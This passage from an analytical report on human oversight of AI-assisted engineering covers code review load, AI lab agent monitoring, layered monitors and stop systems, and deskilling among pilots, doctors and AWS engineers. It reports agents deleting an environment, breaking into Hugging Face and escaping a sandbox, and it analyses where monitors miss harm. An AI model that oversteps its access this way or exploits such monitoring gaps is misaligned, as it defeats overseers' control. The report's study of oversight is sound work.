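| I feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Review leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| Review feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |

Reviewers used to check a senior engineer with a good record less closely than a new hire. One interviewee said this no longer works because he can't tell how much of a change the senior engineer wrote or read, so he has to treat every pull request like an intern's. That takes more time per change, and the number of changes is rising.

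The mentoring result matters for oversight because review is one of the ways junior engineers learn how a system works. If a junior engineer pastes the reviewer's comments into an agent and submits whatever comes back, the code may improve without the engineer becoming more skilled. One senior developer described himself as "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

In the survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews now focus more on things like design and whether the change solves the right problem, while 14% disagreed. This is arguably a better use of an experienced engineer's time than looking for typos. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed), so the survey doesn't show a general loss of understanding.

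AI review tools haven't obviously solved the problem of volume. Of the respondents who had used AI for review or seen its comments, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet developers who used AI to review were slightly more likely to have trouble keeping up. Heavy workloads probably lead people to adopt the tools, so this isn't evidence that the tools make it harder to keep up. 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was inadequate.

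These are opinions from a single company, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. Developers who were unhappy with review may have been more likely to respond. The researchers also chose interviewees mostly for their heavy review loads, and those interviewees were more negative than the survey respondents. For example, interviewees complained that code authors ignored their comments, while survey respondents reported that this had become less common.

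### Faster releases that fail more often

DORA's surveys cover a later stage, when the code reaches live systems. Its 2025 report found that teams that used more AI released software faster, but more of their releases failed or needed urgent repair. Google Cloud (2025) attributes this instability to weaknesses later in the process, such as poor automated tests or slow feedback, that faster development exposes. The previous year's report had also linked AI use to less stable releases.

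Nathen Harvey, who works on DORA's research, told TechTarget (2025) that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve before stability, because companies are always under pressure to move faster. He summarises the result more narrowly in *DORA 2025*, saying that AI often reduces stability "if your foundation isn’t solid" (Harvey, 2025).

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the steady revert rate that He and colleagues found. Their company may have had good tests, and a release can fail without anyone reverting the code. There is also reason to expect instability, because AI-written pull requests tend to be larger and DORA's earlier work linked larger batches of changes to more failures. Still, a survey can't establish that AI caused the instability, since teams in a hurry may both adopt AI sooner and test less.

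Some more dramatic figures warrant caution. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a personal blog post, attributes to a 2026 DORA report a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in incidents per month. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would be merging less than half as many pull requests a month as before, yet the post says AI made teams faster, so the figures may come from different groups. The post also mentions a modelled rise in the share of changes that fail, from 5% to 6%. With that rise, a company that also tripled its number of changes would have 3.6 times as many failures.

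### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon reportedly added more human review after its shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. Junior and mid-level engineers in its retail business would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes, according to a March 2026 *Financial Times* report cited in *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026).

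*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding that an early version of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, and that somebody removed the phrase before managers met to discuss the incidents. CNBC obtained documents in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop.

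Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false, and that the *Financial Times* has corrected some of its original claims.

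There is fairly good evidence that Amazon increased human review of code changes. NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule covers all changes to those systems, whether or not AI helped write them. It remains disputed whether Amazon required senior engineers to do the extra review or singled out AI-assisted changes.

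If Amazon's account is right, having a senior engineer review AI-written code wouldn't have prevented the one AI-related incident, because it involved no AI-written code. Amazon says its systems let an engineer's mistake affect more than it should have, which is a reason to limit how much any single change can break.

Code review can also miss what an agent does directly to a live system. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours. GeekWire relays a *Financial Times* report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon objected to the report blaming its AI tools. If Kiro did do this, code review would not have helped unless Kiro had to submit the deletion as a pull request first.

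Requiring two reviews also takes a lot of reviewers' time now that AI writes code so quickly. The company that He and colleagues studied received about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 it used to receive, and people reviewed about 211 of them. Two human reviews of every pull request would have meant about 620 reviews, nearly triple the work if each of those 211 had only one reviewer. Amazon's reported reset is much easier to staff because it applies only to critical systems and lasts three months.

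## Who monitors AI agents inside the companies that build them?

Other AI models do most of the monitoring of AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. People examine the few cases those models rank as most serious, and decide when to halt a project or release a model. In August 2026, software at Anthropic flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and about 50 of those went to a person.

These agents need closer monitoring than most because they often run on unreleased models, some still in training, and work on the code and computers that the company uses to build the next model.

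### From an agent's record to a person

Each agent leaves a record of its work, including the commands it ran, the results, and usually some of the reasoning it wrote along the way. At the online shop, this would be a log that nobody reads. At OpenAI, software reads it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, followed by a human response. (Misalignment means that a model's behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended.)

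The first layer consists of activation probes, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. They run on every token, or piece of a word, the model produces, so they have to use little compute. When a probe detects something suspicious, the case goes to a reviewing model, then to an investigating agent, and then to a further automated investigation. According to an earlier account, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the later stages examine the whole sequence of actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

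People get involved at the last stage, when the software identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary and pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the job.

This is a better rule for a tired engineer than a permission prompt, because she is supposed to stop the job if she is unsure about an alert. With a prompt, she could click "approve" despite her doubts and carry on. The rule still depends on her responding, because unless the software can halt the job, it will keep running if nobody answers the page.

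OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model output it monitors. That is expensive, but as a company adds agents, it can buy more computing power much faster than it can hire experienced engineers.

### About fifty cases a week

Anthropic has published more about the volume of its monitoring. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the figures by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes two systems. The first checks each action before the agent carries it out, and can block or change it. In August 2026, it blocked about 1 in 47,000 of the agents' more than one billion decisions, or over 20,000 in total. The second reads records of work that agents have finished and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

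People therefore read about one flagged record in 2,000. If each takes 20 minutes, reading 50 takes about 17 hours, less than half of one person's work week. Reading all 100,000 would take more than 800 people working full time.

OpenAI's older figures are surprisingly similar. AINews reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of agent records over five months. People received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about 46 a week, and none at the highest level. The similarity may be a coincidence. OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring since then, so its staff probably get more alerts now.

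The 50 flagged records that Anthropic's reviewers read each week seem to reflect how much people can read more than how much needs reading. If the company's agents did twice as much work, the software might flag 200,000 records a week, and the same reviewers would still read 50, or one in 4,000. Similarly, the code reviewers in He and colleagues' study commented on about three pull requests a month, however many arrived.

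Reading the top 50 is sensible if the software ranks cases well, but reviewers learn little about the other 99,950. If they also read 300 of those at random and found nothing serious, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were serious, but 1% would still be almost 1,000 records a week. Sampling records that no software had flagged would be even more useful, because reviewers could find what the monitor misses. OpenAI says its checks on the monitors include audits of its current internal traffic and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

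Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how much the company checks its agents, although it presents its figures as a measure of how well the company oversees those agents. If a monitor blocks 1 action in 47,000, the agents could be very safe, or the monitor could be missing most of the harm.

### What changed after the Hugging Face break-in

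In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring focused on models that its own staff were using and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success. The company considered these the riskiest and left some other jobs in which models could use tools unmonitored.

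OpenAI first responded by pausing research use of its most capable models for any job that could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. A broad pause is a crude form of human control, but it doesn't require anyone to understand what any particular agent is doing.

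The lasting changes were to what OpenAI monitors and who has the authority to pause a job. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, when it decided that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The same announcement includes the rule that three teams must pause a job unless they can rule out a problem within 30 minutes.

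An incident tested the new arrangement a month later. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timeline from the company's incident report. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

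The monitor worked well here, beating OpenAI's target of alerting people within 30 minutes, and staff responded quickly to the page. If the alert was highest priority, though, they should have paused the run within half an hour, and they were about two hours late. Perhaps they assumed that the automatic stop had worked, or perhaps they couldn't find a quick way to stop the run themselves. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, someone had at least some of the necessary knowledge within 15 minutes, but nobody used the causal power to act on it until much later.

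OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved. The wider pause ended on 1 October.

### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI now has a central system for halting models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A research job must request permission whenever it needs more output from the model. When the system receives an order to stop a job, it marks the job as ended, and the job's next request fails. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

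Control Room also blocks every request if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. Google's Red Button, by comparison, pauses agents when an engineer decides to use it. The drawback of OpenAI's design is that a fault in Control Room could halt the company's most advanced research, but OpenAI no longer has to rely on someone noticing that the stop button has failed.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or system decides to stop the job. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, an alert could take 30 minutes and the human decision another 30, so the stop itself would account for about 1% of the total time. A faster stop would have helped in September only if staff had been struggling to end the run, rather than spending two hours deciding whether to end it.

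OpenAI has removed the human decision in some cases. According to 凤凰网科技, its monitoring software can either raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. After a direct pause, a person decides whether the work may continue. Pausing seems like a good step to automate, because a mistaken pause usually wastes only some research time. But if mistaken pauses became common, researchers would have reason to push for a less sensitive monitor, much as users of Claude Code wrote broad rules to avoid its prompts.

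Even an instant stop would come too late for a deletion like the one at PocketOS. For harm that fast, OpenAI depends on sandboxes and on safeguards that block an action before it runs.

People have much more time to decide whether to move a model from one stage to the next. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, researchers first work with a model in sandboxes, then staff use it under close monitoring, and finally customers get it. OpenAI requires a review before each move. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI says it is still working towards this.

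A review like this resembles approving a plan more than answering a permission prompt, because the reviewers can ask questions and can realistically refuse. But their company loses time and money whenever they refuse, and much of what they know about the model comes from the automated tests and monitors. They have more authority than the engineer who answers a page at night, but they may not have much more independent knowledge.

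### How much of the research AI leads

The work that people have to supervise is growing quickly. Anthropic says Claude "led" about 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described how a whole company works in a July 2026 post on the steps of AI adoption. Bodkin and colleagues quote the post, which put Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, people get involved only when something unusual comes up. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents are at work, Claude starts most of them, and people set the goals.

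| Measure | What it counts | Result | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Research and development work | Claude leads 26% | Make the request, supervise, correct and approve |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Code changes | 88% need a person | Steer or contribute |
| Cherny, July 2026 | A company's way of working | Step 3 of his scale | Handle the exceptions |

Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, but its definition of "leads" includes a human who supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. The 26% therefore can't be compared with the 12% left after subtracting Google's 88% from 100%, as if both figures measured work that AI does alone. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a training program, corrects it once, and approves the finished change. Anthropic would probably count this as work that Claude led, while Google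 would probably count it among the 88% that needed a person, so the figures could differ even if the two companies work in exactly the same way.

They also count different things. Research includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results, which may never appear as a code change. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records such as Slack messages and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. The result depends on how much weight each category gets and whether Claude grades its own contribution fairly. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for small grading errors to explain, but part of it could come from a lot of work moving from just below the "leads" level in February to just above it now.

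The one outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers rather than replacing them. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers.

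None of these measures shows whether the people in charge understand the work. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, an engineer can supervise, correct and approve an agent's work without understanding it. How often people step in is also a poor measure of understanding, since someone may step in because she has read the code and found a flaw, or only because the program crashed. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a colleague who posts as roon said they had little choice but to have another copy of Astra read what the first had produced.

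### When the monitor makes the agent's mistake

A second model is a useful check only if it notices things that the first one missed. The rate at which harm gets through undetected is

undetected harm = rate of harmful actions × share of those actions that the monitor misses

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 task out of 1,000, and the monitor missed 10% of harmful actions when researchers tested it. If the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it will miss harm in 1 task out of 10,000. But agents often do harm because they have misunderstood the situation, and a monitor built on a similar model may misunderstand it in the same way. If the monitor misses half of the agent's harmful actions in real use, it will miss harm in 1 task out of 2,000, five times as often. It would still have caught 90% in the test, because the researchers chose the harmful actions themselves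 instead of using ones that came from the agent's own mistakes.

An agent and its monitor can share a mistake because they reason alike or because they have the same information. At the online shop, the agent's record wouldn't mention the customers' orders, because the agent never looked for them. A monitor from a different company might reason differently, but it would lack the same information. To catch the error, it would have to examine the volume itself. This is one argument for using an agent that can investigate instead of a model that only reads the record.

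More layers don't necessarily help either. In a system like OpenAI's, where each layer passes suspicious cases to the next, a harmful case may need to get through every layer to reach a person. If each of four layers passed on 95% of the harmful cases it received, only about 81% of all harmful cases would reach people. The layers mainly save effort and spare people false alarms. People won't see a harmful case that the first layer misses unless an audit finds it.

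OpenAI's published tests don't establish how large the problem is. OpenAI added new safeguards and replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But somebody had already noticed the misbehaviour in these situations, so the test is weak evidence about misbehaviour that nobody notices. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, and OpenAI considers the model's good behaviour a more important safeguard than monitoring. But a monitor would also raise fewer flags if a more capable model's mistakes were harder to recognise.

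The overlap is probably only partial, because the monitor has one narrow job and no other task to finish, and activation probes inspect the agent's internal activations rather than its own account of what it is doing. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the monitoring in place in July 2026, and OpenAI has since extended it.

People can share a monitor's blind spots too. Anthropic's testers seemed to miss the same things as the company's classifier. An engineer who has 30 minutes to judge an alert will probably start with the monitor's summary. If she no longer reads the code herself, she may have to use another model to check it.

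## Can people still take over when the automation fails?

People can usually still take over, but it may take them hours. They seem to lose the ability to diagnose a fault sooner than the ability to repair it. When automation at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, erased the address of one of its own database services in October 2025, engineers had to step in several times, and the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours. Whether working with AI makes people worse at such work is less certain. A study of Polish doctors found a marked decline within three months, but a later Norwegian trial found none.

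### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this concern about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before AI agents existed. She begins by arguing that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator whatever they can't think how to automate. The operator no longer does the routine work but still has to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

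Taking over is hard for someone who has stopped doing the work. Experienced operators could move a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while novices overshot and had to correct themselves. Bainbridge argues that experts who have only watched for a long time may perform like novices. When the readings swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last adjustment. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result.

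An operator who has to act quickly when an alarm sounds also doesn't have time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

Having operators watch the display all day wouldn't solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which little happened. People also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster and consider more factors than a person can. Bainbridge adds that the most reliable automation may need the most investment in training, since its operators get the least practice.

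Parts of this describe computer operations well. Google's AI Operator passes engineers the incidents it can't resolve, so by design they get the hard ones, and they may know nothing about the service's last few hours when they are paged. The step about watching applies less, because operations teams long ago followed Bainbridge's recommendation and gave that job to automatic alarms, though attention still fades when people approve a long series of agents' actions. Her next question, who notices when the alarm itself fails, still applies. OpenAI's staff faced a version of this problem in September, when a training run that should have stopped automatically kept going.

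Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a bug makes the online shop's server write too many log files, and an agent deletes the old ones every night. The disk never fills, so no alert goes off. The bug gets worse over several months until a single day's logs are more than the disk can hold, and the engineer first learns of the problem when it is already an emergency.

Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. Practice would not have helped anyone stop the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Her argument that operators need practice applies to failures that leave them minutes or hours to act.

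### What airline pilots forgot

Bainbridge expected both manual skill and knowledge to fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that airline pilots had kept their manual skill much better than their knowledge. The researchers put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point on the route to the next.

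The pilots could still fly by hand. During the arrival, each of the 16 pilots had to meet three altitude assignments at each level of automation, for a total of 48 per level. They missed one by more than 300 feet with the autopilot on and five with it off. They almost never strayed off course. Yet only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot how to move the controls, turned off. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-flying skills as a little rusty but largely intact.

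Navigating without the computer went much worse. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. The pilots lost track of where they were and what came next, although nearly all of them could still operate the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon with it. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

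The researchers also made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns pilots about such failures.

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

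The pilots found it easier to notice a fault than to diagnose it. Most eventually worked out what was wrong, but often only after the fault had misled them. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times, and one did so 13 times.

These results matter for operators because repairing a computer system takes almost no hand-eye skill and relies on skills close to those the pilots had trouble with. The engineer at the online shop needs to know what state the system is in, which readings to trust and what to do next. If she has forgotten the command that restores a database, she can look it up or have an agent type it.

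The experiment doesn't prove that automation caused the trouble. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group who flew without automation, so some pilots may never have been good at these tasks. Three of the 16 didn't report much early training in handling confusing instrument readings. The airport was also unfamiliar to most of them, and the researchers had told the co-pilot not to point out mistakes, as a real co-pilot would.

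In an older experiment, which Casner and colleagues set out to extend, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. However, these pilots had stopped flying altogether, while airline pilots still supervise the automation every working day.

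Supervising might be enough to preserve the skill if the supervisor follows what is going on. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. About 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. Following along may preserve the skill, or conscientious pilots may simply be better at both paying attention and navigating. Casner and colleagues suggest more active monitoring as one remedy, but doubt that people can be made much better at paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

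Pilots who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than other pilots with the three failures either. This may be because the training covers only a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to recognise those but not to reason about others.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Doctors offer a more direct test of AI's effect because they can do the same task with or without it. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. The study compared examinations done without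 AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%, with a plausible range from 11% to 47%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

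Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that a heavier workload may have been the cause instead (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The true increase was probably larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived. The objection is serious because a hurried doctor would miss more adenomas whether or not she had ever used AI.

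The decline may also have been less dangerous than it sounds. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). But these were rare enough that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half.

A third response comes from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the study's title. They accept the decline but dispute the term "deskilling", arguing that doctors were reallocating their skill. If AI reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They add that this becomes unsafe when a hospital doesn't preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI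 is missing or misleading. Those are the abilities a takeover requires, so calling the decline reallocation doesn't make the 39 missing cases less relevant.

In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. They add that if using AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy without it, trials that compare examinations with and without AI exaggerate how much it helps.

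The first good follow-up found no lasting harm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The rates for the seven less experienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and their rates before AI and after its removal did not differ significantly after adjustment for differences between patients.

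Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. Researchers in Norway tested doctors after taking the AI away for good, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The decline may therefore be a temporary habit that disappears once people stop expecting help. This would be good news for doctors but less so for operators, who would be in the same position as the Polish doctors because they work with their automation until it fails.

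Other explanations are possible. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so perhaps they never relied on it. The studies also used different measures, and the Norwegian trial didn't count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be most of what less attentive doctors overlook. The results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegians, the plausible range ran from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a fall of between 11% and 24% would fit both studies.

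Operators should probably worry most about failures that come without warning, such as an agent giving an engineer a confident but mistaken diagnosis. Neither study tested this kind of failure. The doctors, for instance, knew when the AI was off.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish doctors and the 747 pilots had learned their work thoroughly before automation took over part of it. Bainbridge noticed in 1983 that the same was true of the people monitoring the first automated plants. They were former manual operators, and they relied on skills that the next generation couldn't be expected to have. An engineer who has restored fifty databases loses some of her skill if she stops for two years, but a new engineer at a company where agents restore the databases never develops that skill at all.

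The two problems probably need different solutions. The first engineer is likely to recognise the situation and recover with a little practice. The second has no earlier skill to refresh, and she may not know which parts of the agent's explanation to question. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand skills assumes pilots mastered them to begin with, and may not hold if airlines cut back early training.

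Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments on how AI affects programmers' learning of a new library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Bodkin and colleagues, those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also weren't significantly faster on average. Because AI was assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by weaker programmers choosing to use it, so this is stronger evidence of causation than either colonoscopy study.

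This evidence covers only a first encounter with a library, so it doesn't show how programmers' skills develop over a career. A programmer who understands little on the first day may learn the rest when her code breaks, or may never need to know it if AI can do the debugging. But the abilities that suffered are the ones a person needs to check an agent's code, and she is less likely to pick them up later if agents also handle the failures she would have learned from.

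The evidence on medical trainees is mixed. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after the AI was removed, but the last phase came about 17 months after the first. If they would normally have improved in that time, a flat result could hide some lost learning. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it. The study compared only six people, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent. Still, an AI that points out polyps could plausibly teach beginners what polyps look like, and it may well teach them more than a tool that finishes the task for them.

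### Fourteen hours at AWS

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure in which the automation broke and people had to fix it because it couldn't repair itself. No AI agent helped cause the failure. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Other computers find it through DNS, which turns names into machines' numeric addresses. Services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and programs update them constantly as machines fail and new ones are added, so nobody could maintain them by hand.

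A program called the DNS Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect. Late in the evening of 19 October 2025, two of the copies got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
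3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region. Its check was now out of date, so it replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, because it was many versions behind. That plan was now the one in use, so DynamoDB's address no longer led to any machine.

The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could update. Engineers had to take over.

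| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB becomes unreachable, and engineers start to investigate |
| 12:38 am | They identify the DNS records as the source |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair the engineers' own tools |
| 2:25 am | They finish restoring the DNS records, but the program that manages AWS's physical servers becomes overloaded |
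| 4:14 am | After trying several other steps, they limit incoming work and restart some of the program's machines |
| 5:28 am | That program recovers, but a backlog builds up in the one that connects new servers to the network |
| 9:36 am | They switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy machines from service |
| 1:50 pm | New servers start normally after engineers lift the last limits |
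| 2:09 pm | They switch the safeguard back on |
| 2:20 pm | The disruption ends for most services |

The original fault lasted about two hours and forty minutes. Its consequences lasted another twelve hours, and operators did not finish restoring one service's customers until the following morning.

Automation made the consequences worse twice. When DynamoDB came back, the server-management program tried to re-establish contact with so many machines that its earlier contacts expired before it finished. It kept adding work and made no progress. Later, working machines began to fail health checks because their network settings hadn't arrived yet, and an automatic safeguard responded by removing capacity that customers needed. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am, and engineers switched the safeguard off almost three hours later.

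Very little of the engineers' work was doing the automation's job by hand. They repaired the DNS records manually, but then mostly slowed down, restarted or switched off programs. To do this, they had to understand why a program was stuck and what intervening would do. AWS had no established procedure for the overloaded server manager, and says its engineers took care not to cause further problems.

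This fits the first part of Bainbridge's argument, since people had to handle a failure that nobody had foreseen. It doesn't show that they had lost skill, because AWS's account doesn't compare them with engineers who had more practice, who might also have taken 50 minutes to find the fault. Part of the delay was unrelated to skill, since some of the tools engineers needed had failed along with DynamoDB. An AI agent could fail in the same way if it runs on the cloud it is supposed to repair.

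Afterwards AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault, so it evidently had another way to manage for a while. It also announced extra protections against wrong DNS plans, a limit on how much capacity the safeguard can remove, better control of incoming work, and new tests of how the server manager recovers. None of these changes is meant to make engineers better at working by hand.

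### Google's case against preserving manual skill

Google would probably approve of that list. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially if they don't scale. As agents take over the simpler repairs, they want SREs to stop responding to incidents directly and instead design the limits within which agents work. SREs would also curate the verified answers that Google uses to test its agents.

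The argument is partly about how best to use experts' time. An engineer who spends a day practising how to drain a cluster by hand gets faster at that task. If she spends the day improving the check for spare capacity in Actus, Google's control program, the improvement applies to every later request, whether it comes from a person or an agent. As the number of changes grows, improving the check looks like a better use of her day.

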